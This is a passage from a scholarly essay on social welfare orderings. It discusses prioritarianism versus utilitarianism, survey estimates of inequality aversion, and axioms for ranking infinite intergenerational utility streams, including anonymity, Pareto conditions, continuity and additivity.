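The geometric mean has another representation that matters more for the theorem. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the utilities (1, 4, 16) become (0, 2, 4) and (4, 4, 4) becomes (2, 2, 2), and both sum to 6. On this scale the planner's rule is the ordinary sum, so it satisfies one-generation additivity. The same holds for every rule that adds up transformed utilities, since the transformed utilities are as valid a list of numbers as the originals.

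Whether this planner is averse to inequality therefore depends on which numbers measure well-being. If the original numbers do, the planner gives priority to the worse-off. If their logarithms do, the planner is a utilitarian, and Ana's gain from 1 to 2 is as large as Cleo's gain from 8 to 16.

Relabeling cannot turn every rule into a sum. The Gini rule with δ = 2 ties (2, 2, 0) with (1, 5, 0), but if Cleo has 10 instead of 0, it ranks (1, 5, 10) above (2, 2, 10). Cleo is equally well off in both options, so a sum on any scale would ignore her, but the Gini ranking depends on her level however the common scale is relabeled. Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, uses this kind of separability to distinguish prioritarianism from egalitarianism. A utilitarian and a planner who uses the Gini rule really disagree on any scale, but a utilitarian and a prioritarian really disagree only if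 something fixes the scale independently of the social ranking. Broome doubts whether prioritarianism is intelligible.

One candidate is a basic notion of amounts of well-being, on which there is simply a fact about whether Ana's gain is as large as Cleo's. Another is the utility scale that represents each person's choices between gambles. Greaves (2015) argues in *Antiprioritarianism* that prioritarianism is an entirely distinct theory on each scale, with a different motivation. On the gambling scale, a prioritarian believes that society should be more cautious about how outcomes are distributed across people than individuals are about their own risks. On the basic scale, prioritarianism implies nothing about how people gamble.

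*Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* (2017) defends Harsanyi by rejecting the assumption that "well-being" has a precise quantitative meaning. If the word does not determine which quantity it refers to, no fact could show that Harsanyi's scale is the wrong one. The same reasoning would weaken the prioritarian's case, because there would be no more reason to treat the original numbers as the measure of well-being than to treat their logarithms that way. The utilitarian's case is also weaker if a planner chooses the scale because it makes the social ranking additive, since additivity is then true by definition and no longer a reason to accept the sum.

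Blackorby and colleagues favor the sum because of the information each rule requires the planner to have. They show that rescaling each person's utility leaves a rule that adds up *g*(*u*) unaffected only if the new utility has the form *g*⁻¹(*aᵢ* + *b* × *g*(*u*)), where *b* is positive and the same for everyone. For the plain sum, people can have separate zeros but must share a common unit. For the geometric mean, people can have separate units but need zeros that are not arbitrary. For the square root, the permitted changes have no obvious interpretation. Blackorby and colleagues find it difficult to justify assuming that a planner has just this kind of information, unless *g* is a straight line.

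Their argument is persuasive for a planner with limited information, but a planner who knows everyone's position on one common scale, including its zero and unit, can use any transformation.

Nebel questions a related argument, that social rankings cannot depend on the unit of measurement and so must not change when every utility is multiplied by the same number. Nebel proposes that a social welfare rule applies to quantities such as 2 utils, not to the bare number 2. Raising someone from 2 to 20 utils is a real improvement, while describing 2 utils as 20 tenths of a util changes nothing. A Kolm–Pollak parameter can have a unit too. A value of 0.1 per util is the same as 0.01 per tenth of a util, and converting both the utilities and the parameter never reverses a ranking. This answers the objection about units but leaves open what makes one gain in well-being as large as another.

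### Estimates from surveys

In *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026) applied Atkinson's and Kolm's formulas to years of healthy life. They told Americans to assume 58 healthy years for the poorest fifth of the population and 72 for the richest, and offered them seven choices between two programs. Program A always added seven years for the rich and three for the poor. Program B added three for the rich and a number for the poor that fell from eight to two. The point at which someone switched from B to A indicates how much that person would give up for equality.

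The median answer corresponds to ε = 9.1, or to a Kolm parameter of 0.1. With either parameter, an extra healthy year for the poorest fifth counts six or seven times as much as one for the richest fifth. For these two groups alone, the mean is 65 years and the equally distributed equivalent is about 62, so the median respondent would give up about three years of average health for equality.

The median does not show how widely participants disagreed. Only 440 of the 965 gave answers consistent enough to classify, and 154 of those chose program B even when it gave both groups less than program A. That choice violates weak Pareto, and no value of ε can represent it. Another 132 always chose A. Shimamoto and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have given the same answer each time to finish quickly.

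An estimate of ε is also specific to the scale on which people made their choices. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* applies ε = 10 to several measures of health in England. The weight on the most deprived group is 4.79 when a continuous questionnaire score measures health, and 21.69 when each person counts only as in good health or not. Under Atkinson's formula, these weights imply that the best-off group has about 17 percent more health than the most deprived group on the first measure and 36 percent more on the second. Raising these ratios to the tenth power turns a moderate difference between the measures into a much larger difference between the weights.

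Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, collected more direct evidence on the choice between rule and scale. They asked 300 people in the UK to rate five imaginary lives for life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and to choose between certain and risky outcomes based on those lives, with the order of the two tasks randomized. In some choices, a medical decision put only the participant's own life at risk. In others, the participant acted as a policymaker choosing between an equal outcome for everyone and an unequal one, without knowing who would gain or lose.

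Each set of choices gives a curve that converts life satisfaction into utility. From each curve, Cooper and colleagues calculated the equally distributed equivalent, which is the level of life satisfaction that would be as good as the actual UK distribution if everyone had it. The mean of that distribution is 7.45. The equivalent is 6.99 with the average curve for personal risk and 6.53 with the average curve for social choices. With the median curves, it is 6.80 for personal risk and 5.69 for social choices.

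A utilitarian who measures well-being by people's choices about risk in their own lives can explain the fall from 7.45 to 6.99 as a feature of the scale, since a step from 3 to 4 may matter more to people than a step from 8 to 9. The further fall to 6.53 is harder to explain this way. Among those who completed the choices that did not involve death, 73 percent were more averse to inequality between people than to risk in their own lives, as a prioritarian using the gambling scale would expect.

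The exact sizes are uncertain. Some choices involved chances as low as one in a million, and people tend to overweight small probabilities. A typical correction for this reduces the gaps below the mean from 0.46–1.76 to 0.30–0.74, although the overall pattern is similar. Participants always faced the personal choices first. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that people may be more cautious when outcomes affect others. Someone who cared about imposing risks, and not at all about equality, would then give the same answers.

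## Anonymity when there are infinitely many generations

The word "finite" in finite anonymity matters only when there is no last generation, as economists who study saving or climate policy often assume. They rank utility streams, which are infinite lists **u** = (*u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃, …) with one entry for each generation in order of time. A planner has to decide how many generations can trade places at once without changing a stream's rank. The more the planner allows, the weaker the version of the Pareto principle that the ranking can satisfy.

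### Ramsey's case against discounting

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save if it lasts forever. He assumed that the planner gives utility the same weight whenever it occurs. He wrote that discounting, which gives later utility less weight, is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination".

An undiscounted sum over endless generations is usually infinite, so it cannot rank most streams. Ramsey supposed that there is a highest obtainable level of utility, which he called Bliss, and minimized the total amount by which society falls short of it. If Bliss is 8, the stream (5, 7, 8, 8, 8, …) falls short by 4 and (6, 6, 7, 8, 8, …) by 5, so the first is better. This total treats all generations alike, since their order does not affect it, and a gain for any of them reduces it. But the method works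 only for streams that approach Bliss fast enough to keep the shortfall finite. A society that always has 7 and one that alternates between 7 and 8 both have infinite shortfalls, so the method cannot rank them.

Treating all generations equally also requires large sacrifices from early ones. In Ramsey's illustration, a family with an income of £500 should save about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Later in the paper he used a discount rate that halves the weight of utility every hundred years.

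Small differences between discount rates have large effects over such periods. According to figures reproduced by Lauwers (2014) in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, a dollar invested now has to return about $16 in 200 years to be worth more than a dollar consumed today if the rate is 1.4 percent a year, and about $206 if it is 2.7 percent.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that a short list of conditions, including continuity, leads to a discounted sum. He admitted that he would prefer on ethical grounds to treat generations alike, but thought the mathematics ruled this out. As Lauwers recounts, he said in his Nobel lecture that denying distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption was "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin". Arrow gave a moral reason for discounting. Without it, if the first generation can make an investment that benefits every later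 one, the total gain exceeds any finite cost, so the first generation should sacrifice almost everything. This is an objection to undiscounted sums of utility rather than to anonymity, since leximin also treats generations alike and would never ask a poor generation to become poorer for the sake of richer ones.

### Diamond's axiom

In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Diamond (1965) asked which sets of axioms force a planner to be impatient. He required that exchanging the utilities of the first generation and any other generation leave the stream equally good. A series of such exchanges can produce any rearrangement of finitely many generations. To exchange the second and third, for example, the planner exchanges the first with the second, then the first with the third, then the first with the second again. For a transitive ranking, Diamond's condition is therefore the same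 as finite anonymity. A planner who halves the weight of utility with each generation violates it, because (1, 0, 0, …) is worth 1 and (0, 1, 0, …) is worth ½.

### Uniform Pareto and continuity

Weak and strong Pareto apply to streams without any change of wording. With infinitely many generations, though, everyone can gain while the gains shrink towards nothing. Every generation is better off in (1, ½, ⅓, ¼, …) than in (0, 0, 0, …), but for any positive amount you choose, all generations after some point gain less than that. This leaves room for a condition weaker than weak Pareto:

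Under uniform Pareto, **u** ≻ **v** if there is a number ε > 0 such that *uₜ* ≥ *vₜ* + ε for every generation *t*.

In a finite society, uniform and weak Pareto are equivalent, because the smallest of finitely many gains is itself a fixed positive amount.

Continuity also needs a more careful definition, because there are many ways to measure the distance between two streams. Diamond's main theorem uses the largest gap between their utilities in any one generation. By that measure, a ranking is continuous if, whenever **u** ≻ **v**, there is some ε > 0 such that **u** stays strictly better as long as each generation's utility in either stream changes by less than ε.

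Ranking streams by their lowest utility meets both conditions, and no rearrangement of a stream affects its rank. (If a stream has no lowest entry, the planner uses the greatest number that no entry falls below, which is 0 for 1, ½, ⅓, ….) Uniform Pareto is about the strongest Pareto condition that continuity allows. According to Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2021), in *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto*, Sakai showed in 2016 that it is the Pareto condition consistent with continuity and finite anonymity. It is a weak requirement, since it allows the lowest-utility rule to tie (0, 9, 9, 9, …) with (0, 0, 0, 0, …).

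### How far generations may change places

Economists have proposed several versions of anonymity for streams. The most common, from weakest to strongest, require indifference to:

- **Finite permutations**, which leave every generation after some date in its place.
- **Fixed-step permutations**, which divide time into blocks of some fixed length and rearrange generations only within each block. Exchanging the first generation with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on for ever is one of these, with blocks of two.
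- **Permutations with π(*t*)/*t* tending to 1**, a condition due to Lauwers. Generations may move further and further, but the distance must become negligible compared with the date. An example is to reverse the order of generations within successive blocks of length 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on.
- **All permutations**. This is strong anonymity.

Strong anonymity contradicts strong Pareto. Take these two streams:

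**u** = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)

**v** = (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)

The first generation is better off in **v** and nobody is worse off, so strong Pareto ranks **v** higher. But both streams contain infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s. We can therefore match the *n*th 0 in **u** with the *n*th 0 in **v**, and do the same with the 1s, so that every entry in each stream has exactly one partner in the other. So **v** is a rearrangement of **u**, and strong anonymity makes the two equally good.

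This matching moves each 0 two places later, the first 1 from the second generation to the first, and every other 1 two places earlier. No entry moves more than two places, so π(*t*)/*t* tends to 1, and strong Pareto already contradicts Lauwers's condition.

Weak Pareto fails in the same way. Lauwers gives an example by Fleurbaey and Michel in which odd-numbered generations have utilities 1, ⅓, ⅕, … and even-numbered ones have 2 − ½, 2 − ¼, 2 − ⅙, …. If the first generation receives the second's utility, each later odd generation receives the previous odd generation's, and each even generation receives the next even generation's, then everybody gains, and again no utility moves more than two places.

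Rearranging generations only within blocks of fixed length avoids the problem. Each block contains the same utilities before and after, so if anyone in it gains, someone else in it must lose. Demichelis, Mitra and Sorger (2010) report in *Intergenerational equity and stationarity* that Mitra and Basu found exactly which sets of permutations are compatible with strong Pareto. For a set to be compatible, repeating any permutation in it must eventually return each generation to its original place. The set must also form a group, so carrying out two of its permutations in succession gives another permutation in the set.

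The group condition is needed because two permutations that are each compatible with strong Pareto can combine into one that isn't. Demichelis and colleagues give an example that we can apply to **u**. Exchanging the first generation with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on turns (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) into (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …). Exchanging the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on turns that into (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …), which is **v**. A planner who accepts strong Pareto can be indifferent to either set of exchanges but not to both.

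### No continuous ranking and no numerical one

Finite anonymity does not directly contradict strong Pareto, since permuting the utilities of finitely many generations cannot make one better off without making another worse off. But together the two axioms rule out much of what economists normally expect of a ranking. Diamond proved that no social welfare ordering satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and continuity, and credited the result to Yaari.

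Strong Pareto, finite anonymity and continuity are incompatible, and the proof is short. Let **u** begin with 0, followed by every fraction from 0 to 1 in some order, with 0 and 1 included. Let **v** be the same stream with the opening 0 replaced by 1. By strong Pareto, **v** is better than **u**. Now rearrange **u** so that the first generation receives 1, the generation that had 1 receives ¾, the one that had ¾ receives ½, the one that had ½ receives ¼, and the one that had ¼ receives the first generation's 0. The result differs from **v** only in that four generations have ¼ less. With steps of one thousandth, a thousand generations would each have a thousandth less. With small enough steps, the rearranged stream is so close to **v** that, by continuity, it must also be better than **u**. This contradicts finite anonymity, which makes the rearranged stream exactly as good as **u**.

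The proof compares only these few streams, so the same conflict arises for a planner who leaves some pairs unranked. Fleurbaey and Michel later proved that no social welfare ordering satisfies even weak Pareto together with finite anonymity and continuity.

Most people would give up continuity, and the proof suggests why. If a thousand generations each lose a thousandth of a unit, the total loss is one unit, and it is still one unit if a million generations each lose a millionth. So for a planner who cares about totals, the rearranged stream never comes close to **v**. Dubey and colleagues quote the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson's observation that for infinite streams a continuity assumption "also reflects a value judgment". Lauwers adds that every ranking is continuous under some definition of distance, so the condition is easy to manipulate.

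Even without continuity, no numerical score for infinite utility streams can satisfy both finite anonymity and strong Pareto. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved this in 2003, even for streams whose only utility levels are 0 and 1. The result follows from a counting argument like the one that rules out a score for leximin.

List the fractions between 0 and 1 as *q*₁, *q*₂, *q*₃, .... For each real number *r* between 0 and 1, let **x**(*r*) be the stream in which generation *n* has 1 if *qₙ* is less than *r*, and 0 otherwise. Let **z**(*r*) be the same stream with a single 0 changed to a 1, which gives it a higher score by strong Pareto. If *s* is greater than *r*, then **x**(*s*) has infinitely many more 1s than **x**(*r*), because infinitely many fractions lie between *r* and *s*. By finite anonymity, we can move the extra 1 in **z**(*r*) to one of those places without changing its score,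 and then **x**(*s*) is better than **z**(*r*) by strong Pareto. The scores of **x**(*r*) and **z**(*r*) are therefore the endpoints of an interval that lies entirely below the interval for *s*. This is impossible for every *r* at once, because there are uncountably many *r* and the real line can't contain uncountably many non-overlapping intervals, so no numerical score satisfies both axioms.

### A ranking that nobody can describe

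Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete and transitive ranking satisfying finite anonymity and strong Pareto exists. Zame (2007) outlines the argument in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*. The argument starts from the Suppes–Sen grading principle, applied to streams with finite rearrangements. This principle is transitive but leaves most pairs of streams unranked. Any relation of this kind has a complete and transitive extension, by a general theorem of Szpilrajn.

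Szpilrajn's theorem does not specify the extension. It depends on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that allows infinitely many arbitrary choices at once without any rule for making them. For example, compare (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) with (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) by total utility up to each date. The first is ahead by 1 at every odd date, and the second by 1 at every even date. A planner could let either the odd or the even dates decide the ranking. To rank every pair of streams this way, the planner must choose consistently, for every possible set of dates, whether that set or the remaining dates decide. Lauwers notes that a free ultrafilter would do this, but that nobody can construct one.

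Fleurbaey and Michel conjectured in 2003 that a planner could not avoid devices like this, and Lauwers and Zame independently proved it. Zame's proof concerns random streams, in which each generation's utility is an independent draw between 0 and 1. Suppose that the ranking is measurable, meaning regular enough for the event that one random stream is better than another to have a probability. Finite rearrangements do not affect which of two streams is better, so by a theorem of probability, the first stream is better with a probability of either 0 or 1. By symmetry, the second is better with the same probability. They cannot both be better with probability 1, so both probabilities are 0 and almost all streams are equally good.

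Suppose we raise every generation's utility by amounts that shrink quickly over time. Zame shows how to choose the amounts so that more than half of all streams, by probability, are raised versions of others. By weak Pareto, a typical stream, once raised, is strictly better than the streams it was previously as good as. This contradicts the conclusion that almost all streams are equally good, so the ranking cannot be measurable. Without the full axiom of choice, the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove that non-measurable sets exist, even with the weaker choice principle that suffices for nearly all of formal economics. So they cannot prove that the planner's ranking exists either.

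Lauwers reached a similar result for streams of 0s and 1s, using another kind of set that no one can construct. Greinecker and Nielsen, in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, later corrected another of Zame's claims, that every finitely anonymous ranking fails to rank almost all pairs strictly. They prove that some finitely anonymous ranking satisfies strong Pareto and ranks almost all pairs strictly. The error does not affect the theorems about measurability and description.

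Lauwers concludes that Svensson's proof barely helps with ranking streams, since a planner cannot consult a ranking that nobody can write down. On this view, a planner who needs an explicit rule can have at most two of completeness, finite anonymity and a reasonably strong Pareto condition. Giving up completeness does the least harm if the policies being considered happen to be comparable. Explicit but incomplete rules include the grading principle and the rule that compares total utility when two streams are identical from some date on.

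### Weakening the Pareto condition

A planner who wants a numerical score can instead ask how many generations must gain before society has to count a change as an improvement. Dubey and colleagues collect the answers for progressively weaker Pareto conditions. In each row of the table, no generation loses and the ranking satisfies finite anonymity.

| Who has to gain | When a numerical function exists |
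|---|---|
| At least one generation (strong Pareto) | never |
| Infinitely many generations | never |
| A share of generations that keeps returning to some positive level | never |
| A share that eventually stays above some positive level | only with finitely many utility levels |
| A share that tends to 100 percent | only with finitely many utility levels |
| All but finitely many generations (almost weak Pareto) | only if no set of utility levels is ordered like the integers |
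| Every generation (weak Pareto) | only if no set of utility levels is ordered like the integers |
| Every generation by a fixed amount (uniform Pareto) | whenever utilities have a lower bound |

"Never" assumes at least two utility levels. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2020) proved the third row with a version of the counting argument above, and showed that no explicit ranking exists in that case either.

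Dubey and Laguzzi prove the most recent result, in the row for almost weak Pareto, in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*. A set is ordered like the integers if its members run upwards without a highest and downwards without a lowest. The levels 1, 2, 3, … contain no such set, because any collection of them has a lowest member. The interval from 0 to 1 contains one, such as …, ⅛, ¼, ½, ¾, ⅞, ….

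When the levels are 1, 2, 3, …, Dubey and Laguzzi build their function from a ranking of streams. They count the generations at level 1 in each stream, and the stream with fewer is better. If the counts are equal, they compare the counts at level 2, and so on, stopping at the first level that infinitely many generations share. So (2, 2, 2, …) is better than (1, 3, 3, 3, …), because it has no generation at level 1. To turn the ranking into a number, they compare each stream with a fixed list of benchmark streams, adding ½ if it is at least as good as the first, ¼ if it is at least as good as the second, and so on.

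The function satisfies strong anonymity because it depends only on the number of generations at each level. It avoids the contradiction with strong Pareto because some improvements don't change its value. For example, (1, 2, 1, 2, …) and (2, 2, 1, 2, …) both have infinitely many generations at level 1 and infinitely many at level 2, so the function ranks them as equally good.

If the utility levels contain a set ordered like the integers, no numerical function exists, and no explicit ranking meets the two conditions. Assuming a smallest unit of well-being, which Lauwers considers natural, does not by itself avoid this problem. If lives can always be one unit better and always one unit worse, the levels are the integers, so the scale also needs a floor or a ceiling. One-generation additivity allows the planner to add or subtract any real number, so it assumes a scale with neither a smallest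 unit nor limits.

### Is it arbitrary to stop at finite permutations?

A planner who accepts finite anonymity must be indifferent between (1, 0, 0, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 0, …), but may still prefer (1, 0, 1, 0, …) to (0, 1, 0, 1, …). Every other generation does well in both of these last two streams, but one generation earlier in the first. Lauwers says this preference reveals a form of impatience. If a later date is no reason to count one generation for less, it is hard to see why it should become a reason when infinitely many pairs of generations swap places at once.

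Fixed-step anonymity removes this preference, but it is no less arbitrary. It permits swapping the first generation with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, but not the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, though there is no ethical difference between the two. Strengthening the axiom further doesn't lead to a natural stopping point either. Lauwers (2010), in *Intergenerational equity, efficiency, and constructibility*, proves that the strongest versions of anonymity compatible with Pareto cannot be constructed. Any version a planner can write down therefore leaves out further permutations that strong Pareto would allow.

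Extending anonymity to fixed-step permutations also conflicts with Koopmans's condition of stationarity, which requires that the ranking of two streams stay the same when the planner adds the same first generation to both. Stationarity lets planners in each generation use the same ranking without overturning earlier plans. Fixed-step anonymity ties (0, 1, 0, 1, …) with (1, 0, 1, 0, …). Adding a 0 in front of each gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …). By fixed-step anonymity, the second of these is as good as (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …), which is a Pareto improvement on the first. The second is therefore strictly better than the first, which violates stationarity.

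The best reply to the charge that finite anonymity is arbitrary is that infinite permutations remove more information than the names of generations. Counting how many people have each utility level is enough to detect every unanimous gain in a finite society, but not in an infinite one. "Infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s" describes both a stream in which 99 percent of generations have 1 and a stream in which 1 percent do, so strong anonymity makes them equally good. A planner who ranks the 99 percent stream higher has to use the order of generations in time, because a percentage of an infinite population depends on the order of counting, but this does not favor earlier generations over later ones. Permutations with π(*t*)/*t* tending to 1 preserve all such percentages, so requiring anonymity only for them is less arbitrary than requiring it only for finite permutations, though it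 means giving up strong Pareto.

The objection to tying (0, 1, 0, 1, …) with (1, 1, 0, 1, …) is that the first generation gains and nobody loses. This assumes that the same people live in both streams. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020), in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*, deny this for climate policy, which changes who will be born and how many. They argue that entry 50 in one stream then has no natural counterpart in the other, and that this supports strong anonymity. The argument is strong for the distant future, but it does not apply to people already alive, who exist whichever policy the planner chooses and can complain if the planner ignores their losses. Strong Pareto is therefore easiest to defend for the first few entries, and an extension of anonymity to infinitely many generations for the rest.

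### Permuting both streams alike

Some economists and philosophers think that anonymity should not require ties at all. Relative anonymity requires only that the ranking of two streams stay the same when the planner applies one permutation to both:

**u** ≿ **v** if and only if **u**^π ≿ **v**^π.

As Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee (2010) explain in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*, relative anonymity is equivalent to ordinary anonymity for complete rankings of finite vectors. The proof is essentially the one by d'Aspremont and Gevers for exchanges between two people. For incomplete rankings, relative anonymity is weaker. A planner who ranks options only by Pareto improvements satisfies it but leaves (9, 4) and (4, 9) unranked. Relative anonymity therefore addresses Gustafsson's worry that a planner could be impartial between two people without judging the outcomes equally good.

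Applied to all permutations, relative anonymity excludes rankings that finite anonymity allows. The best-known is overtaking, which ranks one stream above another if its total utility is higher at every date from some point on. Asheim and colleagues compare (1½, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) with (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …). The total is always higher in the first, by 1½ and ½ in turn. Now move the second generation to first place, every later even-numbered generation two places earlier and every odd-numbered one two places later, in both streams. They become

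(0, 0, 1½, 0, 1, 0, …)

(1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)

and the total is now always higher in the second. Each generation has the same two utilities to compare as before, so the reversal comes entirely from the order of counting.

Asheim and colleagues defend the axiom on the ground that entries often have no natural order. If each entry stands for a person rather than a generation, people who live at the same time could be listed in any order. They think the order of counting should not matter between generations either if the planner treats them equally. The argument is strongest for people alive at the same time, or for a population with infinitely many people in one generation, where the planner has no basis for deciding whom to count first. Between generations, a defender of overtaking can answer that time does provide an order, and that comparing running totals is a reasonable way to judge two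 futures of one society. But this planner must then accept that reordering the same pairs of lives could reverse the choice.

Relative anonymity for all permutations is also inconsistent with strong Pareto and completeness, as Amanda Askell showed. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) gives the proof. Exchanging neighbors turns (1, 0, 1, 0, …) into (0, 1, 0, 1, …) and vice versa, so neither stream can be better. If they were equally good, then reducing the first generation's utility in the first stream to 0 would give (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …), which is worse than (1, 0, 1, 0, …) by strong Pareto and so would also be worse than (0, 1, 0, 1, …). But exchanging the second generation with the third, the fourth with the fifth and so on turns (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) into (0, 1, 0, 1, …) and vice versa, so neither of these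 can be worse. The original two streams are therefore not comparable, which violates completeness.

Goodman and Lederman then ask how much a planner can still rank. If the only utility levels are 0 and 1, strong Pareto and relative anonymity allow at most the following rule. One stream is at least as good as another if finitely many generations are worse off in it, and at least as many are better off. For whole-number utilities, the rule compares the size of the gains and losses instead of the number of generations, and again requires that only finitely many lose. In that setting they add three conditions:

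- The ranking satisfies full additivity.
- Two lotteries are equally good if they give each person the same expected utility.
- If every possible result of a lottery is at least as good as some outcome, so is the lottery.

They prove that no ranking that meets all five conditions can compare any pair that this rule leaves unranked. They derive finite anonymity instead of assuming it.

Goodman and Lederman acknowledge that the condition on expected utility comes close to requiring utilitarianism by itself, so the theorem mainly limits what utilitarians can hope for. The theorem does not extend to cases where welfare can be any real number. If infinitely many generations gain 1 each, and the others lose 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, a planner can rank the change as an improvement without violating any of the five conditions, even though the losses add up to infinity.

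With whole numbers, the five conditions prevent a planner from ranking (1000, 0, 1000, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, 1, …), because infinitely many generations are worse off in the first stream. Almost anyone would choose the first stream. A utilitarian who wants a theory that agrees must either use the order of the generations or reject one of the other conditions.

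## Additivity when there are infinitely many generations

In a finite society, repeating one-generation additivity yields full additivity. With infinitely many generations, repeating it preserves the ranking of two streams only after a finite number of generations have received their entries from the common stream. If the common stream has infinitely many nonzero entries, no finite number of steps adds all of it, so this argument doesn't establish full additivity.

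Continuity extends one-generation additivity to some infinite common streams, but not all. Suppose we add (1, ½, ⅓, ¼, …) to two streams, one generation at a time. After *n* steps, every generation is less than 1/*n* short of its final level, so for large *n* the streams are as close as we like to the final ones. If a continuous ranking has held at every step, it must hold for the final streams too. But if the common stream is (0, 1, 0, 1, …), some generation is always a full unit short, and continuity doesn't help.

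### A rule that meets one axiom and fails the other

The lower limit, or liminf, of a stream is the level that its worst utilities approach in the long run. Formally, it is the limit, as *T* grows, of the greatest number that no utility falls below from date *T* onwards. If a stream has only finitely many utility levels, its lower limit is the lowest level that occurs infinitely often. The lower limit of (0, 5, 3, 5, 3, 5, 3, …) is 3, because 0 occurs only once.

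Ranking streams by their lower limit satisfies one-generation additivity, since a change to one generation's utility never affects the lower limit. It does not satisfy full additivity. Take these two streams:

(0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, …)

(1, 0, 1, 0, …)

Their lower limits are 0.4 and 0, so the first is better. Now add (0, 1, 0, 1, …) to both:

(0.4, 1.4, 0.4, 1.4, …)

(1, 1, 1, 1, …)

The lower limits are now 0.4 and 1, so the second is better.

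The reversal has an egalitarian explanation, much like the one for Ana's inheritance. The added stream removes every bad period from (1, 0, 1, 0, …) but leaves half the generations in the other stream at 0.4, so a planner who worries about recurring bad periods has reason to reverse the ranking. One-generation additivity cannot exclude this rule, because a gain for one generation removes only one bad period and infinitely many remain.

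In a finite society, a critic of full additivity must hold that at some step an equal change for one person should alter the ranking. With infinitely many generations, a planner who uses the lower limit can hold that no such step alters the ranking but that the total change does. Nakamura also considers an intermediate axiom, periodic additivity, which covers the addition of a common stream only when all the streams involved repeat some finite pattern for ever. The lower-limit rule fails this axiom too, since the example uses only repeating streams.

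### Ranking by sums up to a date

The proof of transfer indifference changes only one generation's utility, so it also works for infinite streams. The consequences depend on which Pareto condition the planner adds.

Suppose two streams agree after some date *T*, and the first has the larger total up to *T*. In each stream, transfers among the first *T* generations can give each of them the mean of their utilities. Each of them is then better off in the first stream, and every later generation is equally well off in both, so the first stream is better by strong Pareto. If the totals are equal, the two streams are equally good.

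Weak Pareto would not be enough, because the generations after *T* gain nothing, and no finite series of transfers can spread a gain to all of them. Weak Pareto and both axioms are compatible with treating any two streams that agree after some date as equally good. One such ranking counts a stream as better than another if all but finitely many generations are better off in it, and counts the two as equally good if all but finitely many generations have the same utility in both. This partial ranking extends to a complete one by Szpilrajn's theorem.

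The economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra published a criterion in 2007 that goes slightly beyond streams with a common tail. Under the Basu–Mitra criterion, **u** is at least as good as **v** if there is a date *T* such that

*u*₁ + … + *u*_T ≥ *v*₁ + … + *v*_T, and *uₜ* ≥ *vₜ* for every *t* > *T*.

As Lauwers presents it, the criterion is based on strong Pareto, finite anonymity and partial translation scale invariance, which requires that if **u** ≿ **v** and the two streams agree after some date, then **u** + **w** ≿ **v** + **w** for any stream **w**. A ranking, even an incomplete one, satisfies all three axioms if and only if it agrees with the criterion on every pair that the criterion ranks.

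The third axiom lets the planner add an infinite stream, but only to pairs that agree after some date, whereas one-generation additivity applies to all pairs but changes one entry at a time. Together with strong Pareto and finite anonymity, one-generation additivity also yields every ranking that the criterion makes, because the planner can equalize utilities up to *T* by transfers, as above, and later generations are no worse off in **u** by assumption.

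Lauwers illustrates the criterion with three streams in which utility eventually stays at 0.5. In the first, 3,001 generations have 0.3 before utility rises to 0.5. In the second, 2,000 generations have 0.2. In the third, 1,000 generations have 0.1 and the next 1,000 have 0.3. Over the first 3,001 generations, the totals are 900.3, 900.5 and 900.5, so the criterion ranks the second and third streams equally, and both above the first. The corresponding version of leximin ranks the first stream highest and the third lowest, because the worst-off generations have 0.3 in the first, 0.2 in the second and 0.1 in the third.

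As d'Aspremont (2007) points out in *Formal welfarism and intergenerational equity*, the criterion also satisfies full additivity. Whether **u** is at least as good as **v** depends only on the differences *uₜ* − *vₜ*, and adding a common stream to both leaves these unchanged. The order in which generations are counted does not matter either, because any finite group can replace the first *T* generations, provided that nobody outside the group loses.

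d'Aspremont shows how little a planner has to accept to be committed to these sums. Suppose the planner ranks two streams by the sum whenever only two people's interests conflict and nobody else loses. Then the planner must use the sum for any finite group. With three people, a transfer between the first and the third can give the third the same utility in both streams, which leaves a comparison between two people, and larger groups follow in the same way. A planner who adds up the utilities of two people alive today must therefore add up utilities across generations as well. d'Aspremont admits that this can look very restrictive, since it imposes the present generation's moral judgments on all later ones. He also sees an advantage in it, because later generations who reason in the same way will agree with the original ranking.

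The same spreading occurs with leximin and with sums of transformed utilities, so it is not a reason to prefer the plain sum. The two axioms favor the plain sum because together they imply transfer indifference.

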